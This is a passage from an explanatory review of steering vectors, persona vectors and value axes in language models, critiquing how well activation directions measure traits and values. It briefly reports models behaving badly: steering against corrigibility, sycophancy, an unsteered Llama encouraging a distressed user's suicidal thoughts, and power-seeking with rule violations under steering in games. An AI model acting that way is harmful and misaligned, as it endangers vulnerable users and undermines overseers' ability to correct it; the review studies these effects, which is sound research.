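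Each of their pairs consists of the same multiple-choice question followed by two different answer letters. One question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang, and asks whether it consents. Agreeing counts as corrigible, which means willing to accept correction. The researchers recorded the activation at the answer letter and averaged the differences. Their formula can be set beside the sociologists':

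Word axis: (1/n) Σ [w(xᵢ) − w(yᵢ)]

Activation axis at layer L: (1/n) Σ [a_L(pᵢ, cᵢ⁺) − a_L(pᵢ, cᵢ⁻)]

In the word axis, w(xᵢ) and w(yᵢ) are the fixed vectors of two opposed seed words. In the activation axis, pᵢ is a question, cᵢ⁺ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, cᵢ⁻ is the other letter, and a_L is the activation at layer L. Both formulas average the differences between paired vectors, so pairing the same vectors differently would not change either axis.

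Pairs are still useful for choosing the examples. Each question appears once on each side, so its topic and wording largely cancel out. The answer letters cancel only if each behaviour is labelled A about as often as B. Panickssery and colleagues note that activations always separate by letter, and found that they also separate by behaviour from about a third of the way through the model.

### Reading and steering

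Researchers use the resulting direction in two ways. Reading projects an activation onto the direction, exactly as with a word axis. Steering adds the direction to the activation while the model is running:

h ← h + c v,

where h is the activation, v is the direction scaled to length one, and c is the strength. Because v has length one, (h + cv) · v = h · v + c, so steering raises the projection by exactly c. In the invented example from earlier, "boxing" has a reading of −0.48 on the affluence axis. Adding the axis to its vector once moves the projection to +0.52.

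This change is simple arithmetic and would happen with any direction, including a random one. The informative test is whether the model's answers change after the later layers process the altered activation. Panickssery and colleagues measured this on 50 new questions per behaviour. In the larger Llama 2 model, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 after adding the vector and 0.45 after subtracting it. For sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, the figures were 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56, so adding the vector did not raise the probability as intended.

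They also used the vectors to take readings, computing the cosine between a vector and the activation at each token of a reply. When the model refused to help break into a friend's Instagram account, "I cannot help" had a positive reading on the refusal axis, but the words describing the break-in in the same reply had a negative one. A reading for the whole reply therefore depends on which tokens the researcher includes.

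A reading shows that the activations for two kinds of text differ along a direction, but the model may not use that difference. Steering shows that moving activations along the direction changes the output, though not necessarily in the way the label describes.

### Persona vectors

The best-known attempt to read character traits from activations is the work on persona vectors that Runjin Chen and colleagues published in 2025. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, and *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) both use this recipe, with small variations:

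1. Give the model instructions to show a trait, such as altruism, and contrasting instructions not to show it.
2. Ask the same questions under both sets of instructions and collect the replies.
3. Have another language model score each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* keeps only pairs in which the altruistic reply scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50.
4. Average the activations over all tokens of each reply, and subtract the average for one set of replies from the average for the other.

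The replies are the model's own writing, so they are closer to ordinary use than answer letters are. They also differ from one another in more ways than answer letters do, and these differences can affect the axis. If altruistic replies are longer and warmer, for example, length and warmth become part of it.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) report in *The Assistant Axis* that Chen's team used persona vectors to detect changes in a model's character after further training. Lu's team extended the method from traits to 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost. They gave three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) five different instructions for each role and asked 240 questions under each instruction, which produced 1,200 replies per role. They then removed replies that didn't fit the role and averaged the middle-layer activations for the rest.

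The main dimension along which the roles differed was similar in all three models. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts lay at one end, and roles such as reviewer and consultant lay at the other, close to the model's normal behaviour. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for normal replies minus the average for all the roles.

The researchers used the axis to follow simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Readings stayed near the Assistant end when the user wanted help with coding or writing, and moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of the model's own nature. They call this movement persona drift. The user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the readings, so a simpler explanation may be that the axis partly measures the topic and tone of the text.

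Another test is better evidence that the readings are related to behaviour. The researchers had the models play a role for one turn, took a reading, and then asked a harmful question. The further the first reply lay from the Assistant end, the more often the model gave a harmful answer (correlations between 0.39 and 0.52). The readings explain roughly 15–27% of the variation in harmful answers, somewhat less than the class axis explained in survey ratings. The axis also misses distinctions that matter. "Angel" and "demon" lay about equally far from the Assistant end, but the demon role led to more harmful answers.

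Lu and colleagues also combined reading with steering. Their method, activation capping, adds the axis only when a reading falls below a set minimum, and adds just enough to bring the reading back to that minimum. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, the unmodified Llama model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. With capping, it identified the signs of distress and suggested that the user contact other people.

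Zeng and colleagues tested how many traits the method can handle by trying 53 in two smaller models. They called a trait natural if the model already showed it strongly without steering, steerable if steering brought it out, and intractable if the method failed. Qwen3-8B had 24 natural traits, 28 steerable ones and one intractable one. The counts for gpt-oss-20b were 29, 18 and 5. They could not build an axis for the remaining trait, "evil", in the usual way because gpt-oss-20b refused to write the positive examples. Methods of this kind can only produce an axis for a trait the model is able and willing to act out. Zeng and colleagues did not compare their vectors with random ones of the same length, so some of the steering effects may not be specific to the trait.

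*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) built directions for 385 traits and compared the similarities among them with the similarities among the same traits in human data. The correlation was 0.76, and it was still 0.61 without the component along which the directions varied most, so a single contrast, such as good against bad, does not explain the whole match. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses projections onto such directions to estimate a model's scores on the Big Five personality traits. A human-like arrangement of traits is weak support for such scores because it can come from the training text alone, as can the arrangement of value concepts.

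### Choices that a word axis never required

To build an axis inside a language model, researchers must choose a layer, token positions, a prompt format and a version of the model. Steering the model along the axis also requires choosing a strength.

**Layer.** Panickssery and colleagues got the largest effects at layer 13 of the smaller Llama 2 model. Zeng and colleagues most often got them at layer 20 of Qwen3-8B and layer 15 of gpt-oss-20b. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, found that steering worked best about a quarter of the way through Llama models and 41–51% of the way through Qwen and Gemma models. The best layer can differ even within one model. For Qwen 2.5-7B, Liu and colleagues chose layer 11, whereas *Persona Vectors in Games* used layer 20. The two studies built their axes differently and measured different behaviours, so both choices may be reasonable,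 but neither layer is an obvious default for measuring a trait.

**Token positions.** Liu and colleagues built each of their axes twice from the same scenarios, once from short rationales for a choice and once from the final answers. The average cosine between the two versions was only 0.37. In one scenario, both versions of the organisation axis made the model leave six bags of groceries unpacked. It explained that this felt more spontaneous and flexible with the rationale axis, but wrote that it was not in the mood to unpack with the answer axis. A test that recorded only the choice would have missed this difference. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) takes separate readings at the last token of the prompt and over the whole reply, because the reading at the last prompt token reflects the context before the model has written anything.

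An axis built in one kind of situation may work less well in another. Liu and colleagues built axes from scenarios in which the model decides what it would do itself. Switching from negative to positive steering changed how often the model made the target choice by 80 percentage points in new scenarios of the same kind, and by 67 points when the model carried out a task for a user.

**Base or instruction-tuned model.** A base model has only learned to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model was further trained as an assistant. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main differences among roles in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma. However, they ran both on replies written by the instruction-tuned version, so the shared text may account for some of the similarity. The version seems to matter more for human values. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues,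 2026) compared value vectors with a psychological theory that arranges values on a circle, and the correlation fell from 0.46 in a base model to 0.24 in its instruction-tuned version.

**Steering strength.** Panickssery and colleagues found that large strengths made the text worse. Strengths are also not directly comparable across layers, because activations generally grow longer from one layer to the next, so the same addition becomes a smaller share of the total. Liu and colleagues discarded settings in which more than 1% of the answers were unusable. In some early layers, steering had seemed very effective only because the model had stopped giving clear answers.

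### Are concepts stored as directions?

All these methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model stores concepts as directions in its activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify their methods without testing it.

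The linear representation hypothesis has a strong version, that every feature a network uses is a direction, and a weak version, that some are. Clear counterexamples to the strong version include the days of the week, which several language models represent as a circle that no single direction can capture, and numbers, which some models represent as a spiral. Braun concludes that the strong version is almost certainly false for current kinds of language models, but that directions approximate some concepts well over a useful range. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that the number of features a layer can hold as directions may grow exponentially with its number of neurons, so storage space is not the obstacle to the strong version.

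The weak version is well supported but provides little information about any particular concept. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a linear representation has a definite meaning only for a specified model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature. Their best example is a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers looked for directions that indicated whether a square held a black or a white piece, and were right only 62–75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when they looked for "my piece" and "your piece" instead. The network had the information, but the researchers had first categorized it differently from the network. Likewise, a researcher might look for benevolence in a model that instead distinguishes what its users approve of from what they disapprove of.

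The difference-in-means formula can't detect such a mismatch, because it returns a direction for any two sets of texts, whether or not the model represents the concept the researcher has in mind.

A direction's meaning can also change during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted a direction in Gemma 3 that separated true from false "yes" or "no" answers to factual questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. After the model was told that it was "opposite day" and shown a few reversed answers, false answers scored as more factual than true ones. An axis for ethics reversed in the same way.

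One explanation is that the axes had measured the expected answer, which is normally also the true or ethical one. The researchers therefore fitted a new factuality axis that also worked on opposite day, then replayed to Gemma an existing conversation about whether an AI is conscious. Readings for basic science questions stayed about the same, but those for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" reversed. Gemma had not written the conversation, so having it in the context was enough to cause the reversal. Stories clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. Steering along a direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

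Lampinen and colleagues describe this as a problem of construct validity. It also complicates the findings on persona drift, because a falling reading on the Assistant Axis could mean that the model's persona has changed or that the axis no longer measures the same thing. Lu and colleagues tested the link between axis readings and harmful answers after a single turn, when the conversation has had little time to alter the axis. For longer conversations, they rely mainly on individual cases.

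### Good for prediction, poor for measurement

Plisiecki offers a more general reason for caution, which he calls the prediction-measurement gap. Developers judge a representation by how well it works for prediction or search. For that purpose, it is enough that the information is present somewhere and that later layers can extract it. Measurement requires more, because the researcher has to find the information with a simple operation such as a projection and separate it from everything else. He proposes four criteria for a good measuring instrument, each with a possible test:

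- Distances and directions should be stable and easy to interpret. The similarities between words should stay about the same when a researcher uses a different sample of text.
- Researchers should be able to trace a direction back to language. Annotators who see only the words or passages closest to it should agree on what it represents.
- Meaning should matter more than surface form. Two sentences that mean the same should be more similar than two that look alike but differ in meaning.
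- The structure should resemble human categories, although reliability takes priority.

Activations do poorly on several of these criteria. Even capital letters and the way a word splits into tokens affect them. Tracing is also difficult, because an average of differences may not match an activation produced by any real text.

Plisiecki's paper makes an argument without reporting experiments, but the results from BERT partly support it. BERT predicts words in context far better than GloVe, yet its unprocessed activations gave fewer consistent axes. But the same results show that fairly simple processing can close the gap, and Kozlowski and Boutyline's results for Llama also suggest that activations can measure some everyday properties well.

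Plisiecki's argument gives a sociologist who studies newspapers a reason to keep using fixed word vectors. An auditor of a language model can't use them instead, because word vectors trained on a text contain no information about how a particular model processes it. For language models, Plisiecki's longer-term proposal is a "meaning atlas", a collection of phrases, definitions and typical examples that would serve as fixed reference points for interpreting directions. He expects that researchers could build one only for a particular field or concept, since covering all of language would be too hard.

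## What have axes for values and morality shown in language models?

Work on language models began with one axis for right and wrong and has since moved on to sets of axes for ten or twenty values. Researchers can check a single axis only against outside evidence, such as human ratings or a model's behaviour. With a set of axes, they can also check whether the axes relate to one another as psychologists expect.

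### The moral direction in BERT

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for a direction in BERT that separates things people should do from things they shouldn't. They chose 54 verbs, including "steal", "lie", "love" and "help", put each into ten questions such as "Should I steal?", and averaged each verb's ten vectors. They applied PCA to the 54 averages and called the first component the moral direction. A sentence's score is its projection onto this direction, scaled so that "kill people" scores −1.

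The method follows Bolukbasi's gender axis but uses no opposed pairs. Instead, PCA finds the largest difference among the verbs, moral or not. The researchers had picked verbs from the top, middle and bottom of an earlier moral scale, so the largest difference was likely to be a moral one, but it still accounted for only about 26% of the variation. With randomly chosen verbs, the first component accounted for about 15%, and its scores had at best a moderate correlation with human ratings. The direction therefore depends a good deal on the choice of verbs, and morality is not the main difference among BERT's embeddings of actions in general.

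To test the direction, the researchers asked 29 students in Darmstadt and 234 crowdworkers from ten countries 117 yes-or-no questions, such as whether one should kill time. The direction's scores correlated at 0.78 with the students' answers and 0.79 with the crowdworkers', well above the correlation of about 0.55 that Kozlowski and colleagues found for class. However, many of the questions were about clearly good or clearly bad acts, and such a wide spread raises a correlation. Some questions also contained verbs that the researchers had used to build the direction.

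| Action | Moral direction | Students | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Stealing | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The direction scored killing people and killing time differently, which shows that the score depends on more than the verb. But eating meat scored as badly as stealing, and helping old people scored barely better than neutral.

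Schramowski and colleagues interpret the direction as a measure of text associations. They write that it reflects the norms of the unknown people who wrote BERT's training text, and that they do not claim BERT understands morality. They also used it as a filter for GPT-2, removing any candidate word that would have pushed the sentence's score below a threshold. For prompts that were already toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 0.71 to 0.31. Because the filter scores GPT-2's sentences with BERT, it provides no information about GPT-2's own values.

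### The moral direction in five languages

In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) tried the method in Arabic, Czech, German, English and Chinese. They translated the verbs and questions by machine, built a direction in each language, and compared its scores with the ratings from the original study.

The method mostly failed when researchers averaged a standard model's activations over the tokens of each sentence. For XLM-R, a model trained on many languages, the correlations ranged from −0.30 in English to 0.10 in Chinese. They rose to between 0.74 and 0.86 after the researchers trained the models further on pairs of sentences, labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it. Schramowski and colleagues also used a version of BERT with extra training on sentence pairs. The moral direction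 may therefore come partly from this training, which could teach a model to separate opposites that are close together in its ordinary activations.

Hämmerl and colleagues compared all five languages with the same set of ratings, and the original study had not collected any specifically from Arabic or Czech speakers. Good correlations in all five languages therefore do not show that the method captured five different moral cultures.

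They then scored film subtitles and inspected the sentences whose scores differed most from their translations' scores. Single words often decided the score. "Traitors like you!" scored positive in English, probably because of "like you". XLM-R gave a positive score to the German "Pures Gift", which means "pure poison", probably because "Gift" looks like the English word for a present. It also gave the German for "I'll strangle you!" a high score of 0.90, for no clear reason. The researchers picked the most extreme disagreements, so these cases show what kinds of error occur but not how often.

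The researchers also gave the models a standard moral questionnaire. The direction often gave low scores to statements condemning cruelty because they contain words about cruelty, although a person who cares about cruelty would agree with them. The researchers had to remove negations, reword statements and reverse some scores. Even then, no model matched the average pattern of answers from Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States or China. A direction whose scores match people's judgments of simple acts can therefore fail to measure how much weight someone gives to different moral concerns.

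### Two theories of human values

The questionnaire comes from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed. The theory divides moral concerns into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Later versions add liberty, or split fairness into equality and proportionality (giving people what they deserve). The theory calls care and most forms of fairness "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and the other three foundations "binding" because they hold groups together. Hämmerl and colleagues note that critics have disputed the claim that the foundations are innate and have called the choice of foundations contrived.

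Several studies have applied moral foundations theory to language models. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trains a classifier for each foundation and measures the cosines between the classifiers' directions to see whether the two groups of foundations separate. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) builds its directions from short moral scenarios and tests them on Reddit posts labelled by people. Both study how models represent moral concepts. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) treats a model's questionnaire answers as its moral profile and compares changing them with a persona description in the prompt and with a steering vector. The questionnaire answers are closer to a measure of disposition, although they rely on what the model writes about itself.

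The theory makes only a rough geometric prediction, that foundations in the same group should be more alike. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values is far more specific. It defines ten values by the goals they express. Stimulation, for example, is the pursuit of excitement and novelty, and benevolence is concern for people close to oneself. Schwartz concluded from questionnaires in many countries that these values form a circle. Neighbouring values, such as achievement and power, have compatible goals, while values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, tend to conflict.

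The circle has four broad regions. Openness to change lies opposite conservation, which covers security, conformity and tradition. Self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power, lies opposite self-transcendence, which covers benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Later versions divide the ten values more finely, for example by separating security for oneself from security for society, but keep their order around the circle.

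### Do value vectors form a circle?

In *Steering Geometry*, published in September 2026, Abootorabi and colleagues tested whether value vectors from language models are arranged as Schwartz's theory predicts. They used a 20-value version of the circle and collected 26,428 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value, and an answer that doesn't.

About 97% of the examples came from a collection of 9,324 arguments on politics, religion and other subjects, which crowdworkers had labelled with the values each argument expresses. The researchers turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used its supporting reason as the answer that expresses the value. A language model wrote the other answer, for instance by objecting to the cost of a proposal. The researchers checked 100 of these answers by hand and judged 89 to be valid. For the main experiments, they sampled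 200 examples per value, using 90% to build the vector and the rest to test it.

They then compared the vectors with the circle:

1. They built one vector per value, in the simplest case as a difference in means.
2. They subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each. This removed whatever the vectors had in common, such as a general difference between human and machine writing.
3. They calculated the cosine between every two vectors, which gave 190 cosines.
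4. They worked out what each cosine would be if the values were evenly spaced on a circle. Neighbours are then 18 degrees apart, so two values separated by k steps have a predicted cosine of cos(18° × k). This is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites.
5. They computed the rank correlation between the real and predicted cosines, which compares only their order.

Equal spacing is a simplification, because Schwartz's theory specifies the order of the values but not the distances between them. Human questionnaires also reproduce the circle only approximately, so even human data would not give a correlation of 1.

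Abootorabi and colleagues compared seven steering methods. Four start from the activations for the two kinds of answer. The simplest is the difference in means. SAS uses a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network, to split each activation into many features, then takes the same difference. SphericalSteer rotates activations towards the difference in means instead of adding it. ODESteer moves them in small steps towards the region where a classifier predicts the value. The other three methods (OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer) use the model's output rather than the positions of the activations, adjusting the vector to make the model more likely to give the answer with the value.

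These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B. The last column gives the increase, in percentage points, in how often the steered base model chose the answer that expresses the value.

| Method | Fit to the circle, base model | Fit after instruction tuning | Steering gain, base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations without steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
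| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |

OPT steered the base model about as well as SAS, but its vectors had almost no circular structure. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that such methods find shortcuts. Many different directions can make a model prefer one answer to another, and an optimiser can return any of them. Steering well is therefore poor evidence that a vector represents the value it is named after.

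The comparison is less even in Llama 3.1-8B, where the three methods optimised on output gained 6 to 7.5 points and the difference in means gained 17.6. The lack of structure in that model could partly come from weaker vectors. The paper also reports the difference in means' fit to the circle in this model as 0.37 in its comparison of models and 0.50 in its comparison of methods, so differences of about 0.1 between methods or models may mean little.

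Within the same family, larger models fitted the circle better. The correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.46 between the smallest and largest Qwen3.5 models tested, and from 0.13 to 0.41 in Gemma 3. Size alone does not explain the fit, since the much larger Gemma 4 31B reached only 0.38.

The drop in fit after instruction tuning matters for auditing because nearly all the models people use are instruction-tuned. The fit got worse for every method and also for the activations without steering. Abootorabi and colleagues describe this as a drift in the geometry of values. Developers train assistants to be caring, capable and law-abiding all at once, so a tuned model might treat values that conflict in people as compatible. The worse fit therefore doesn't imply that the tuned model has worse values or none.

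The researchers also steered the model towards each value in turn and measured its accuracy on questions about the other 19. They then removed the general effects of strong vectors and easy questions. With the four methods based on activations, steering towards a value tended to raise accuracy on neighbouring values and lower it on opposing ones. The other three methods showed little of this pattern.

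Part of this result follows from arithmetic. If two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.5, adding the first with strength c also raises the projection on the second by 0.5c. The experiment shows that the geometry affects the model's answers, but it is weaker evidence that the geometry predicts these side effects better than ordinary steering success does. Across 14 combinations of method and model, the expected pattern of side effects correlated at 0.84 with the fit to the circle and at 0.78 with the steering gain. With only 14 combinations, that difference is too small to be convincing.

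Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the geometric test with Moral Foundations Theory, using 200 examples for each of six foundations. For the methods based on activations, the average cosine was 0.04 to 0.10 higher for pairs of foundations within the same group (individualizing or binding) than for pairs from different groups. For the other methods, the difference was between −0.03 and 0.03. This agrees with the main result, but six foundations give only 15 pairs.

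### How strong is the evidence for the circle?

The paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻¹³ for the correlation of 0.51. The p-value formula assumes that the 190 pairs are independent, but they come from only 20 vectors. Each vector appears in 19 pairs, so one badly estimated vector affects 19 cosines.

A permutation test avoids this assumption. It works like the p-value of the WEAT:

1. Calculate the correlation with the correct names on the vectors.
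2. Shuffle the 20 names among the vectors, so that the vector for hedonism might now be called "tradition", and calculate the correlation again.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of correlations, counting the real one, that are at least as high as the real one.

Shuffling changes only which vector is assigned to which place on the circle. The vectors, their cosines and the dependence among them stay the same. With 9,999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 10,000.

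The likely result of shuffling can be estimated without the vectors. On an evenly spaced circle, every value has the same set of distances to the other 19, so most of the effect of shared vectors cancels out. The shuffled correlations should therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.08, only slightly more than for 190 independent pairs. The correlation of 0.46 for the difference in means is then almost six standard deviations above zero, and the 0.24 after instruction tuning is about three. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the better results, although a figure like 10⁻¹³ is not credible because shuffled correlations may not follow a bell curve.

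A permutation test cannot show why the values fit the circle, though. The 20 values include several with the same first name, such as the two kinds of security and the four kinds of universalism, and these are neighbours on the circle. Any system that sorts texts by topic would probably place them close together. If the 11 pairs with a shared first name all had the same high cosine and the other 179 pairs all had the same low one, the rank correlation with the circle would be 0.35, even though this arrangement contains no conflict between values. Real cosines are noisier, so shared names probably contribute less. A stricter test would keep values with the same first name together and shuffle whole groups.

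The steering results partly answer this objection. Abootorabi and colleagues averaged the side effects at each of the ten possible distances on the circle and checked whether the averages declined steadily with distance. The rank correlation between closeness and side effect reached 0.99 in Llama for the best method and 0.83 in Qwen. Shared names affect only the three shortest distances, so they are unlikely to produce such a steady decline alone.

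The labels are another possible source of the circle. Crowdworkers could give an argument several labels, and the average argument has almost three. If they often labelled the same arguments with both benevolence and universalism, the vectors for the two values would come from similar texts and point in similar directions. The circle would then come from the crowdworkers' judgments rather than from how the model represents values.

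Abootorabi and colleagues ran three checks, with these results for the rank correlation:

| | Original | New examples | Paraphrased | Mostly single labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, Qwen | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| SAS, Qwen | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Activations without steering, Qwen | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Difference in means, Llama | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
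| SAS, Llama | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The new examples did not overlap with the original ones, so the result does not depend on one sample. For the paraphrased version, a language model rewrote the questions and both answers, so the circle is unlikely to come from particular wordings or from the contrast between human and machine writing.

The check on labels is less reassuring because correlations fell in the subset that favoured examples with one label. Only about half of the examples in that subset had a single label, so a subset with single labels throughout might lower the correlations further. The researchers point out that the fit of the activations without steering also fell, which suggests that the change in examples explains part of the drop. The methods based on activations still clearly outperformed the others, whose correlations stayed below 0.08. This reply supports the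 comparison between methods better than it supports the figure of 0.51. A more cautious estimate for a difference in means in a base model is about 0.3 to 0.45.

The study measures how the model represents concepts, and it may also measure associations in the training text. Those associations could produce a partial circle of values, much as they produce the circle of months that Karkada and colleagues studied. Building the 20 vectors from the same arguments with ordinary word embeddings would show how much of the structure is already in the text.

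An auditor mainly wants to know which values a model favours, and can't learn this from the angles between its value vectors, even if the vectors form a perfect circle. In Schwartz's theory, people share the same circle of values but differ in which ones they put first. A ruthless person and a generous one may both see power and benevolence as opposites.

### Values with and without instructions

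Abootorabi and colleagues took their examples from other people's arguments, whereas Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, used models' own replies, mainly from small Qwen and Llama models, to build vectors for Schwartz's ten values. They collected 26,334 questions that users had asked chatbots and had each model answer them twice, once with no instructions about values (the intrinsic condition) and once with instructions to prioritise a certain value (the prompted condition).

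GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each reply expressed the value. In each condition, the researchers subtracted the mean for replies that didn't express the value from the mean for replies that did. The two resulting vectors for each value overlapped but were not identical.

Both kinds of vector changed the models' answers to Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents rate how similar they are to the people described. For Qwen2.5-7B on a six-point scale, the intrinsic vectors raised the score for the target value by 1.86 points on average and the prompted vectors by 2.44. The vectors came from English text but also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. In text-based games, steering towards power increased power-seeking and rule violations, and steering towards benevolence reduced both. The games are better evidence than the questionnaire because they measure choices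 rather than self-descriptions.

Frequent words in the replies included "work" and "project" with the intrinsic achievement vector, and "achievement" and "goals" with the prompted one. The prompted vector seems to make the model name the value, while the intrinsic vector brings in situations where the value usually matters. The intrinsic vector may therefore also measure topic. Questions about careers probably lead to more replies that express achievement, so the vector could partly contrast careers with other subjects.

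Han and colleagues also subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted vector for each value. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.48. The researchers suggest that this common direction represents compliance with instructions. Two harmless tasks gave mixed support for this interpretation. Steering Llama along the common direction made it somewhat better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translations, from 46% to 52%, but worse at following instructions about format and length. Whatever the direction represents, prompted vectors contain something not specific to any value. This could also affect persona vectors, which are usually built using instructions.

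To test for Schwartz's circle, the researchers extracted the direction that each value's intrinsic and prompted vectors share. They rotated and scaled the arrangement of these directions to match the circle as closely as possible, then reported the share of the variation that the match explained. They included two baselines, random directions and shuffled names.

| Model and level of detail | Value directions | Random directions | Shuffled names |
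|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, four regions | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, four regions | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ten values | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, ten values | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The results look considerably weaker when compared with the baselines. Random directions reach a fit of 0.56, compared with the reported 0.71, because four points are easy to match by rotating and scaling them. For ten values, Llama's directions fit the circle hardly better than random ones. Han and colleagues conclude that the models reflect the theory, but their figures support this moderately for Qwen2.5-7B and only weakly for Llama. All of these models are instruction-tuned, and Abootorabi and colleagues also found a weaker circle in instruction-tuned models.

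The vectors measure how a model represents the expression of a value, and the steering experiments show that this representation can affect the model's output. Neither measures how strongly the unsteered model holds the value.

### Values measured from answers

Other researchers have studied disposition more directly, through models' answers. In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined how a change in one value affects others. They gave Gemma-2B and Llama 3 8B a yes-or-no questionnaire on 17 characteristics, including empathy, achievement and social cynicism. To vary the answers, they assigned the models 100 invented roles, each with a name, job and personality type, plus an empty role. They also strengthened 25 features from a sparse autoencoder, one at a time.

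This produced 2,525 sets of scores for each model. An algorithm then drew a graph of causes and effects, based on which scores remained related after controlling for the others. For comparison, GPT-4o produced a second graph, guided by Schwartz's theory.

The researchers tested both graphs on new roles and questions. When a value changed, they counted how often the values marked as its effects in each graph also changed, and how often the unmarked values did.

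| Model and cause of the change | Own graph: marked / not marked | GPT-4o's graph: marked / not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, role | 0.69 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.60 |
| Gemma, feature | 0.57 / 0.51 | 0.43 / 0.53 |
| Llama, role | 0.57 / 0.47 | 0.45 / 0.50 |
| Llama, feature | 0.74 / 0.46 | 0.49 / 0.55 |

The models' own graphs partly predicted which values would change, but about half of the values that should have stayed the same also changed. With GPT-4o's graph, the marked values changed less often than the others.

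Kang and colleagues' comparison doesn't support their conclusion that the models' values are structured differently from human values, because it used no human data. The graph meant to represent human values contains GPT-4o's guesses. Schwartz's theory covers compatibility and conflict between values, not causes and effects, and several of the 17 characteristics, such as anxiety disorder, are not values in his sense. A fair test would give the same questionnaire to people and draw their graph with the same algorithm.

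The finding about side effects is more useful. Assigning a role changed an average of 14.6 of the 17 scores in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, while strengthening one feature changed only about four in either model. The study measures disposition only through short answers about hypothetical behaviour, mostly given by a model playing a role.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 human respondents. They asked the models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, each in 625 invented situations that varied in economic conditions, social norms, risk and hierarchy. They then converted the models' and the humans' answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. The paper calls each model's ten scores a "value vector", but the scores come from survey answers, not activations.

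The models clustered in a narrow region, mostly outside the range of the human groups. For most models, the distance to the closest country was greater than the distance between any two countries. Nine of the twelve closed models listed were most similar to a group of human respondents that makes up 10.5% of the sample and has high scores for stimulation, power and self-direction.

The distance from human averages is the stronger result, because it uses real survey data and many models. But it depends on how the researchers matched survey questions to Schwartz's values. That matching may not work well, because the paper describes the largest human group as high in stimulation and self-direction, while its table lists power, universalism and conformity as that group's top three values.

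The narrowness of the cluster is harder to interpret, because the variation within a country is between people, while the variation within a model comes from asking one system the same questions in different situations. One person who took the survey 625 times would probably also vary less than a whole country.

Like Kang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues measured a model's disposition by how it describes itself, and the scores changed with the situation. Descriptions of social norms significantly changed the scores for eight of the ten values, and descriptions of hierarchy changed six. A model's average score therefore depends on which situations the researchers invented. Zhang and colleagues also warn that surveys designed for people may miss features of a model's values that have no human counterpart, and suggest that future tools look for these features in the model's internal representations.

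## Do steering-vector studies repeat the problems of word axes?

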